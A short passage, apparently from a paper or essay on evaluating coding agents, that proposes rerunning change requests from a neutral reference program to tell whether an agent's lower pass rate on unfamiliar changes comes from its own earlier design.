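Even if the two types of change are equally hard, A's drop doesn't prove that it designs for the familiar ones. It may just be better at adding a language when asked. To check, researchers could run every continuation again from a reference program that neither agent wrote. If A still passed 60% of familiar changes and 30% of unfamiliar ones, its own earlier design would not be the cause. If its results from the reference program were about equal, say 45% and 42%, the drop would come from the code A wrote before the change. Finding a language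 interface in that code, including in tasks that stopped after the first request, would then be strong evidence of change overfitting.
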